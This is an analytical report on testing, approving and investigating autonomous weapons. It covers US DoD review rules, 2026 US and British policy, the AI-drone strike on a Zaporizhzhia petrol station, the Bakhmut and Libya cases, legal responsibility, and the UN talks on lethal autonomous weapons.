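Simulation works well for testing the software's logic. Testers can cut the link at thousands of different moments in an attack, restart the clock or shift the calculated position by 300 metres, and check that the munition never fires against its instructions. They could never try so many combinations with real munitions. Under the directive, they are to use modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" to confirm that critical safety features still work after a software change.

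Simulation provides much weaker evidence of how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Someone has to create the simulated lorries, and 24,000 simulated streets that reuse 50 models of lorry may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. The simulated pictures may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the software. For example, retraining Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detector on artificially darkened pictures barely helped it find people in real night-time pictures.

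Testers can check a simulator against a smaller number of real trials. If the simulated error rate of 0.1% is accurate, 300 real trials should produce 0.3 mistakes on average, and three or more only about 0.4% of the time. Three mistakes would therefore be a strong reason to distrust the simulator. Finding no mistakes would be weaker evidence in the simulator's favour, because a real error rate of nearly 1% could still produce that result.

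A compromise is to fly an unarmed drone with the same camera and software over real streets and record what it would have attacked. People then have to find out what each vehicle was, which is slow but can't hurt anyone.

### Testing the parts together

Developers often give recognition, communications and the operator's controls to different teams, who test them separately. Multiplying the teams' results can badly understate the risk. In an invented example, the recognition team finds false alarms on 0.1% of civilian vehicles, the operator catches 80% of the wrong targets referred to her, and the link is down 10% of the time. The munition refers every target to her while the link works and keeps attacking on its own when the link fails.

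On these figures, the munition wrongly attacks 0.02% of civilian vehicles with the link up and 0.1% with it down, or 0.028% overall. But the link fails mostly when the munition is low among buildings, where recognition also tends to be worse. If the false-alarm rate there is 1%, the overall rate of wrongful attacks is 0.118%, more than four times the estimate. About 85% of those attacks would then happen with the link down, a condition the recognition team never tested.

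The same test should cover the confidence threshold, because a program that minimises expected loss can lower the threshold when the link fails. Testers need to run each of the eight urban conditions with the link up and with it down. That doubles the number of trials from 24,000 to 48,000, unless the weapon can't select targets without a link. Testers then mainly have to confirm that it stops selecting them when the link fails. Ending permission to use force when the link is lost therefore has a practical advantage, because it reduces the testing needed.

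### The senior review

Three officials must approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon at each of two stages, development and fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, decide at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. A working group that includes lawyers and testers supports the officials.

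Before development, reviewers check that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", and that the planned testing is in proportion to the harm a mistake could cause. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the controls. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways, and that someone will monitor changes in the operational environment. This monitoring may matter most for a weapon that will fly over a city under bombardment.

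Semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised weapons that defend against attacks by equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. They all still need a legal review and testing. A supplier can avoid the senior review by having its munition classed as semi-autonomous, so the directive calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. An investigator should ask for that document and check whether it covers what the weapon does when it loses communications.

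The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. But a waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often weapons go through the senior review. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. When asked in January 2023 whether any had needed it since, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The armed forces may have built nothing that needed review, or programmes may have categorised their weapons to avoid it. Congress has started to ask for more information. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database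 of AI laws, describes an enacted provision on notification of waivers. The provision also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

### After a software change

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside that approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Moving a munition from open country to a city should clearly count. A programme manager might not consider a new threshold a substantial change, even though lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 in the earlier example more than doubled the number of vehicles attacked.

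Frequent updates also make the sample-size problem worse, because the 3,000 trials tested only one version. A developer who releases a new version every month can't repeat 96 weeks of testing for each one. The directive adds to the problem by requiring that engineers be able to reprogram AI weapons rapidly.

Testers can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded flights. If the two disagree on only 40 of 30,000 vehicles, people can examine those 40 and see whether the new version is better or worse. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or how either performs on streets that the recordings don't cover. The recordings also become less useful for testing once developers have used them to correct mistakes, because the software may then do well on them but no better elsewhere. Someone other than the developer should therefore keep a separate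 set of recordings that the developer never sees.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires a person to review and approve any change that an AI tool makes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A reviewer should insist that the engagement threshold and lost-link behaviour count as safety-critical. However, the approval rule applies to code that AI wrote, so it may not apply when a person changes one number in a settings file.

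### US policy in 2026

In June, a White House memorandum ordered a new edition of the directive, which was due by 3 September. It doesn't seem to be public yet, though the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell whether it restores the old rule on lost links or changes the senior review, so the 2023 edition remains the best guide.

According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memorandum, which covers more than weapons, directs agencies to speed up their use of AI and ensure that systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It also calls for a plan for more computing capacity, including an AI test range that could be used for some of the trials that weapons need.

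The US military approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV. The new text envisages actions that AI starts and people monitor, but it also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and has new material on reducing civilian harm. The doctrine doesn't approve any weapon, but it can affect approvals because senior officials must check, before a weapon is fielded, that doctrine and training let commanders exercise appropriate judgement. If doctrine comes to treat monitoring as enough, a weapon could pass that check with less human involvement than before, even with no change to the directive's wording.

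The biggest organisational change is Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September. It is meant to combine the military's scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January.

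MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a 19 October letter in which the leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems they expand and which they cut. They also promise not to declare systems ready on paper. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

Exercises with real units can expose faults that a supplier's test misses. Competitions, however, are poor evidence of safety, because they show which weapon did best and not whether it was good enough. Suppose ten weapons each mistake 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, and each is tested on 100 civilian vehicles. Any one weapon has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, so there is a 99% chance that at least one will finish with a perfect record, even though every weapon's error rate is ten times the permitted 0.1%.

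Combat is a poor first test because mistakes kill people and the evidence is often destroyed with the munition. The directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", regardless of how a programme buys the weapon, so a weapon used in combat is already fielded. An autonomous weapon that is not exempt should therefore have had both senior approvals, or a waiver, before its first strike.

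National Law Review lists a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Giving one body both testing and deployment can speed up repairs, but it also lets people under pressure to deploy a weapon help decide whether it passed. The same article describes a Senate proposal for a rival robotics command, which would also have authority over its own operational tests.

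*US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army's leadership ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October. According to National Law Review, the order also speeds up work on "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and other systems for fielding by the 2028 fiscal year, which ends in September 2028, 104 weeks after the order. The 24,000 trials in the earlier example would take 96 of those weeks, with no change to the software in that time. Some of these systems may never attack anything in a city or select their own targets, but testers will need to start soon on any that do.

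### The people who check

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and others under the office's oversight, and judges whether autonomous weapons have met the testing standard. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its earlier staff, and ended its contractor support, calling some of its functions redundant. The services do much of the testing themselves, so the cut doesn't halve the number of trials, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to question a test plan that covers only clear daylight.

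KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* summarises a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 involving weapons or tools that use AI. They asked about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, including verification and real-time monitoring.

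Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, which is mildly reassuring because teams are supposed to find them. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. This is more troubling, because monitoring is how a unit would learn that changes to a street had made an old test irrelevant.

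Ten projects are too few to support a claim about the other 290 or more. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. The ten included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memorandum and aren't binding rules. However, the directive does require a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can be fielded.

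In 2023, the office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and more clearly define the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

Congress may turn some of these expectations into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it explains no better than the directive does. Horowitz told NOTUS that he is less worried about a possible rewrite of the directive, because he trusts the military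 to want reliable weapons. But he said it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law. The reporting requirements would probably do more to protect civilians, because Congress could compare test results with later incidents.

### The British debate

British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a person choose every target, though Britain had apparently made no decision by early December. Other NATO countries are debating similar steps, according to Semafor.

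Britain's requirement for human involvement may already be looser than this suggests. Its published 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean that a person approves each target or that a commander sets the target profile, area and period in advance. If officials have been following a stricter rule in practice, dropping it could change what British forces do without changing the published wording.

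Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would still have to review each new weapon under Article 36. The review would be harder if a person no longer chose every target, because lawyers could not rely partly on that person's judgement to satisfy the rule of distinction. They would have to rely on the software's error rate in each setting, and measuring that would take something like the thousands of trials described above. A minister who proposes to drop the requirement for a person to choose every target should be able to say how many such trials British forces have run, and where.

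### Too slow or too thin

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also causes deaths. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. It wants US forces to experiment in their own exercises now and systematically analyze how the weapons fail. Hegseth went further in a January speech quoted by KJZZ, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

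Hegseth has applied this view to weapons that shoot down drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, he said lawyers should review such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a memorandum, apparently the same one, was reissued in November, so anyone relying on the ten-day deadline should check the corrected text.

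Much of this is reasonable, since two of the memorandum's four main targets are delays in connecting equipment to networks and in assigning radio frequencies, which have little to do with whether a weapon hits the wrong thing. A unit under drone attack may also lose soldiers while it waits for approval. But many of these weapons could be exempt from senior review because they are supervised defences against equipment, which would leave the legal and safety reviews as their main checks. The memorandum also requires approvers to reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. A drone is arguably the same threat over a desert base as over a block of flats, but over the flats, shots that miss it and falling debris could hit residents.

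Human Rights Watch thinks the existing process is inadequate even without these changes. It objects that nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of human judgement or made clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive also doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Others think the directive does more to help weapons get approved than to stop them. Horowitz, presenting the 2023 edition, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense after the edition's release thought its flowchart and working group would help programmes through the process, and saw no major new limits.

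Whether a review justifies the delay depends partly on how likely the weapon is to have a serious fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weapon would save two lives a month and a review takes three months, so six people die because of the delay. If the review would catch a fault that would otherwise kill 40 civilians, and all deaths count equally, the review is justified when the chance of such a fault is above 15%. Nobody knows that chance before testing, but supporters of speed tend to assume that faults are rare and critics that they are likely.

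A few dozen trials in smoke and darkness take days and can reveal a gross fault before anyone has to decide about the remaining months of testing. If the weapon passes them and the need is urgent, officials can approve it only for the tested conditions, over a small area and until a fixed date, while testing continues. Hegseth's memorandum already allows time-limited approvals for counter-drone weapons when testing points to low or manageable risk. For a weapon that selects its own targets in a city, the approval should lapse automatically on the fixed date, so that officials must review the new test results before anyone can use the weapon again.

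## Investigating a strike

Tests and approvals can only predict how a weapon will behave, so after a strike an investigator has to establish what the weapon did and whether anyone had permitted it. Autonomy makes this harder because no pilot can explain the final decision, and the explosion can destroy whatever the munition recorded.

### Six questions and the records that answer them

The investigator should begin with the order, because nobody can tell whether a strike was a mistake without knowing what the commander meant the weapon to hit.

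| Question | Records that would answer it | What wreckage alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone authorise, who was it, and when? | The order, with its area, period and threshold; the launch log | A stored route or search area, if the memory survives, but not who approved it |
| What could the weapon select? | Target profile, software version, approval documents | Whether it had a camera and a computer; the list of target types, if readable |
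| What score did the object get, and what was the threshold? | Engagement log with the picture behind the score; settings file | The threshold, if readable; the score only if the computer stored it |
| Were the link and the position signal working? | Message logs from both ends, navigation log, recordings by radio monitors nearby | Whether it carried a radio; the point of impact |
| What had changed on the ground? | The commander's last pictures of the place, security cameras, phone videos, witnesses | Almost nothing |
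| Could anyone have stopped it? | Lost-link setting, the operator's log and workload, tests of the abort command | Whether it could receive a command at all |

Suppose the munition over the invented district destroyed the flatbed carrying drainpipes. If the order permitted attacks on truck-mounted rocket launchers, the strike was a mistake. But if someone had widened the profile to "long trucks with a rack" to catch disguised launchers, the software followed its instructions, and the investigator should look for the person who wrote them.

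Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a missing score by running the recovered software on new pictures of a similar lorry, taken from the direction of the attack. The result is less reliable if the light, angle or software version differs from that of the strike. If the lorry scores about 0.96 against a threshold of 0.95, the software probably worked as set, and the fault lies in the profile, the threshold or the decision to use the weapon there. If it never scores above 0.80, smoke, a different software version or a changed setting may explain the strike.

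Investigators need the communication logs from both the operator's station and the munition. If the operator's log shows that she sent an abort command at 14:29:50, and the munition's log shows that it received its last message at 14:29:40, then she tried to stop the attack and couldn't. Investigators should also compare the navigation log with the location of the crater. If the log puts the munition inside the permitted district and the crater is 300 metres outside it, either the calculated position was wrong or someone altered the log. The crater is better evidence of where the munition struck, because a false signal can't change its location.

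Most of these records belong to the side that fired. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that weapons that work with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. That applies to records made in flight, but the order, profile, threshold, lost-link setting and software version all exist before launch, and a unit can keep a copy on the ground at almost no cost. A legislator could require this for every autonomous weapon. Investigators could then use the copy to answer the first two questions and half of the third, even if the munition left only fragments.

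Wreckage can mislead too. An explosion can tear off an antenna, so a missing antenna is stronger evidence that the drone never had one if the drone failed to explode. A computer in the wreckage shows that the drone could have recognised objects, but not that it did so on that flight. The same debris may also support opposite readings. After a drone came down on Kyiv's central square, the Ukrainian news site SocPortal reported that its coloured circles might mark a weapon that searches for targets on its own, but also that the drone might have communicated over mobile networks.

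### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of the building next to it and exploded, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the explosion scattered shrapnel over the area.

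Accounts now agree on the deaths, the date and the place, but reports on the day gave different tolls. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported one death and ten injuries in the city, while RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two deaths and nine injuries. Drones hit more than one petrol station that day, so an investigator would have to work out which strike injured whom.

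There is also good evidence that Russia has put small AI computers into the Molniya, the mass-produced drone that carried out the attack. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two unexploded Molniyas, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in each. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product.

Most of what the public knows about the drone that killed the three comes from the account of Ukrainian investigators, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone had a video camera but no antennas for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was not encrypted, so experts could see stored pictures of the terrain, which it could use to stay on course. They also found code that they say showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise and attack.

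Outsiders haven't been able to check these findings, though they may well be right. Meduza notes that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of this drone. Press accounts also differ about its condition. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from Czech public television, describes it as surprisingly well preserved. That is odd for a drone that exploded, and may result from confusion with the two intact drones, which Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks.

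The distinction matters because finding modules in two drones is only weak evidence that a third carried one. Even if investigators had picked the two drones at random, finding a module in both would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with only 22% of Molniyas carrying one (0.22² is about 0.05). The drones weren't picked at random, and experimental drones may fail to explode more often than ordinary ones. An independent examiner should therefore ask for the serial number of the module from the petrol station, photographs of where it lay, and a record of everyone who has handled it since.

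The claim that the software chose its own target is a reasonable inference. Radio silence makes a live pilot very unlikely, because a pilot who steers by video needs the drone to transmit it. But Rzeczpospolita points out that missing antennas alone don't prove that a drone chose its target, since it could have followed a programmed route. The evidence for a choice comes from the code. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

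Finding recognition software on the computer doesn't show that its output steered this flight. Investigators could check the code for a connection between recognising an object and changing course, and any video of the attack for a late turn towards an object. The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact doesn't show what it was aiming at. Hitting a propane tank would have been some evidence of its target. So far, the belief that it was aiming at the tanks is based on the code and on what was at the station.

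Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider left that caveat out of its headline, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), as did several other outlets.

For most of the six questions, the public record is thin:

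- Nobody has published the order or named the unit, so we don't know whether operators chose this station, its tanks or a wider area, and therefore whether the drone was semi-autonomous or autonomous.
- Nothing public gives a score or a threshold. The recovered code might contain the threshold, and investigators could run the software on pictures of the station from the direction of the attack.
- The stored terrain pictures suggest that the drone didn't depend on satellite navigation. If they end at this station, they would also be good evidence of what the operators chose.
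- Nobody has said how old the operators' pictures of the station were, or whether the software had any rule for holding back when people were present.

We know more about whether anyone could have stopped it. If the drone had no radio, nobody on the Russian side could have called it off after launch. That would have been the result of a decision made before the flight, not of a lost link. Jamming a control signal would not have stopped the drone either, but the defenders could still shoot such drones down. Irtafax reported that they destroyed 58 drones, including Molniyas, over Zaporizhzhia in a day.

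### Error or intended result

Hitting the wall was almost certainly an error, but Russian forces probably meant to attack a petrol station. Ivan Fedorov, the regional governor, said that day that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since morning. 24 Kanal's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* lists attacks on stations in Sumy on 4 July, Izium on 5 July and Kharkiv on 6 July. Another drone attack set fire to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed one person, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье*. The fuel company Ukrnafta says Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of 2026.

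Early reports attributed the attack in Izium to rocket artillery, which can't recognise targets. This suggests that people had already decided to attack petrol stations and that the AI drone was one more means of doing it. ČT24 reports that the drone's software had learned to recognise civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations, and the Ukrainian experts say the code marked such objects for attack. The ability to recognise them wouldn't by itself show hostile intent, since a careful designer would also teach the software to recognise objects it must avoid.

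If they are right, the recognition software may have worked perfectly. A score of 0.99 for "propane tank" would have been accurate but would not have protected anyone. With better obstacle avoidance, the drone would have reached the tanks, where the explosion might have killed more people or fewer. None of the technical safeguards described so far helps when the target profile describes a civilian object.

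Russia could argue that the station was a military objective because army vehicles refuelled there. This is possible in principle, since armies need fuel, but Russia hasn't publicly made the case for this station, and the law presumes that such places are civilian when there is doubt. Even if the station was a lawful target, the strike still had to be proportionate. Workers and drivers are normally present at a working petrol station in daytime, so whoever sent the drone had good reason to expect people there.

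Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for ways to determine whether the use of an autonomous weapon against civilians was intentional or negligent. In this case, the order and the training data would probably show which it was. If the order named a military depot and the drone confused it with the station, the deaths came from a mistake. If the order was to attack petrol stations, the attack was intentional and the collision with the wall matters little.

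### Bakhmut and Libya

In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, the order is known but the result is not, the reverse of the Zaporizhzhia case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front line, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed".

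That is an unusually plain description of what someone authorised, but we know much less about what the drones did. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and their crews concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". Others have since reported this as at least two dead combatants. Kokhanovskyy wasn't there and said that an unnamed military unit had run the test, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that no recording of the attack exists. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine has not confirmed the test and probably won't.

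A later flight can find bodies but can't easily show what killed them, especially on a front line where artillery and piloted drones are also in use. Investigators would need pictures of the same ground from just before the test. They would also want to know what happened to the other drones. If each hit used up one drone, the hits on two soldiers and a truck account for three of the ten. The other seven may have found nothing, missed or struck something that nobody noticed. Without video, nobody can tell whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy said the test took place about two years before the interview, which would be mid-2024, but he also said it was during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

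Still, his account has some weight. The test he described went against his government's policy, since Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to help identify and confirm targets, and people seldom invent stories that could embarrass their own side. But he makes drones, and he spoke at a press event while the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax that policy, so he had a commercial interest in showing that the technology works.

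The Libyan case has the weakest evidence of the three. In a 2021 report, a UN panel of experts on Libya said that forces there might have used the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, as an autonomous weapon in 2020. Glavcom notes that nobody has confirmed any deaths from it. The panel said that such munitions could attack without a data connection to an operator. That capability doesn't show that an autonomous attack took place, because a drone that can work alone may also work under an operator's control. The manufacturer, STM, has denied that the Kargu-2 attacks without an operator's decision.

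An investigator in Libya would have to begin with the settings of each drone on each flight, and nobody has published them. News articles have often called the Libyan case the first time an autonomous weapon killed someone, but the evidence supports only the claim that the weapon was there and may have been able to attack autonomously.

### Who answers for a strike

Four parties may bear responsibility for an unlawful strike: the state, the commander, the operator and the developer. The state's position is the simplest. Under Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if nobody proves that a particular soldier meant to kill. But no one goes to prison under this kind of responsibility, and a state that denies the strike is unlikely to pay.

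Individuals are harder to hold to account. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the law relies on individual intent, which is hard to apply when no person takes part in the final choice of target. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

For this strike, the argument is weaker than it looks. Gunners and bomber crews seldom know who their victims will be, and the law has never required them to. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. A prosecutor who could prove that someone knowingly sent the drone to attack a civilian petrol station wouldn't need to prove that the sender wanted these three people dead. The statute also treats a result as intended if a person knows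 that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. On the day of the strike, Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for violating the laws of war, combined with intentional killing. Intentional killing may be harder to prove for a drone that missed.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills in a way nobody could foresee, at a moment nobody could observe. His argument is stronger when the commander was aiming at a lawful target. The usual reply is that whoever activates a weapon is responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand. Horowitz and Heller's view that people make the decision to kill supports this reply.

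Investigators should judge the commander's decision to activate the weapon. He chose an area, a period and a level of risk, and they can ask whether those choices were reasonable given what he knew. If he sent the weapon over a city where nobody had tested it, he can't excuse himself by saying that the particular mistake was unforeseeable. The consequences for him can range from a reprimand to a murder trial. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a careless commander may face only military discipline or his own country's courts. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't cover this case either, because it makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates, and a drone can't commit a crime.

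How foreseeable a death is also depends on whose decision we examine. Suppose, for illustration, that each launch has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake. A commander who launches one munition will probably hit none, but an official who approves a hundred launches should expect five such strikes and, if the launches are independent, has a 99.4% chance of at least one. The official can't call those strikes unforeseeable. This doesn't make him a criminal, since the law tolerates some mistakes in war, but he is the person who should have to explain why 5% was acceptable, and an investigation that examines only the unit that launched the munition will miss him.

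Applied to the flatbed, the same reasoning leads to different people depending on what the records show:

| What the investigator finds | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The commander used the munition in a district for which nobody had approved it | The commander |
| The operator saw people arrive, had a working link and did nothing | The operator |
| A technician lowered the threshold without permission | The technician, and whoever allowed him to change it |
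| The supplier hid failed tests | The supplier, and any official who should have noticed |
| Everyone followed a well-tested plan, and a rare mistake occurred | Perhaps no individual; the state can still compensate the family |

Only the last row describes a real gap in individual responsibility, and the same gap exists with other weapons. A bomb with a hidden manufacturing fault can also kill the wrong people when nobody is to blame. Autonomy may make such cases more common because software can fail in more ways that testing hasn't revealed. It also spreads the relevant decisions among more people, each of whom can blame another. Small Wars Journal says that commanders remain legally responsible, but that it becomes less clear whether engineers, manufacturers, commanders or the state should answer.

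Developers currently face the fewest consequences, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these systems to be liable. Such liability would have to distinguish between companies. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia makes the Jetson Orin for students, programmers and start-ups, among others, and doesn't sell it in Russia, although resellers do. Whoever trained the software to attack propane tanks was much more directly involved in the deaths. If that person knew the tanks stood at working petrol stations, they seem more like someone who helped plan the attack than a component maker.

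The larger gap is in the evidence. The law seems adequate to judge whoever ordered the strike in Zaporizhzhia, but nobody outside Russia can name him. A commander near Bakhmut may have acted lawfully but would have no recording to prove it. Anyone who activates a weapon that nobody can watch or recall should therefore have to keep the order, the settings and the last pictures of the area, and failing to keep them should itself be an offence. Otherwise, a commander could make himself harder to prosecute by choosing a weapon that leaves no record.

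## International rules under negotiation

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a commander who keeps no record of a strike answers only to the general law of armed conflict and his own state's rules. States have discussed common rules for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block it.

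In 2023 the parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to write a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning a list of what an agreement might contain that left open whether it would be binding. National delegations did the work during 30 days of formal meetings spread across three years.

### The December 2025 draft

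The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the provisions in a single draft that he revised as talks went on. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft doesn't define the phrase but lists measures that states should take to achieve it:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
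- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a person.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

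None of these limits is numerical. A forty-minute search of 4 square kilometres is limited in area and duration, but so is the 24-hour search of 100 square miles that Trumbull imagined. The numbers are left open because forty minutes could be needlessly short over open sea and far too long over a market. As a result, the commander who wants to use the weapon also decides what suits the context.

The draft's prohibitions are firmer. It forbids weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also forbids any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

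### What changed by September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had formally stopped the clock to meet the deadline. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, noted that the text was not yet public. Much of what outsiders know about the report comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and from delegates' remarks at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

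| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, exercised "directly or indirectly" (Italy) |
| Use with effects that people can't anticipate and limit | Prohibited | Prohibition not retained (Brazil, ICRC) |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
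| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | Only with human intervention | Limit missing (France, Norway) |
| Legal review after modification | Recommended for changes with a significant effect | Removed (Ireland) |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed before the final draft |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | Recommended | Unclear |

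The accounts conflict on the last row, which matters most to a commander. No delegation listed its four limits among the losses, which suggests that they survived in some form. But Norway said the report contains only some of the measures relevant to human control, and the ICRC said it restates general principles without giving developers and users specific operational guidance. A reviewer should check the adopted wording before relying on the December limits.

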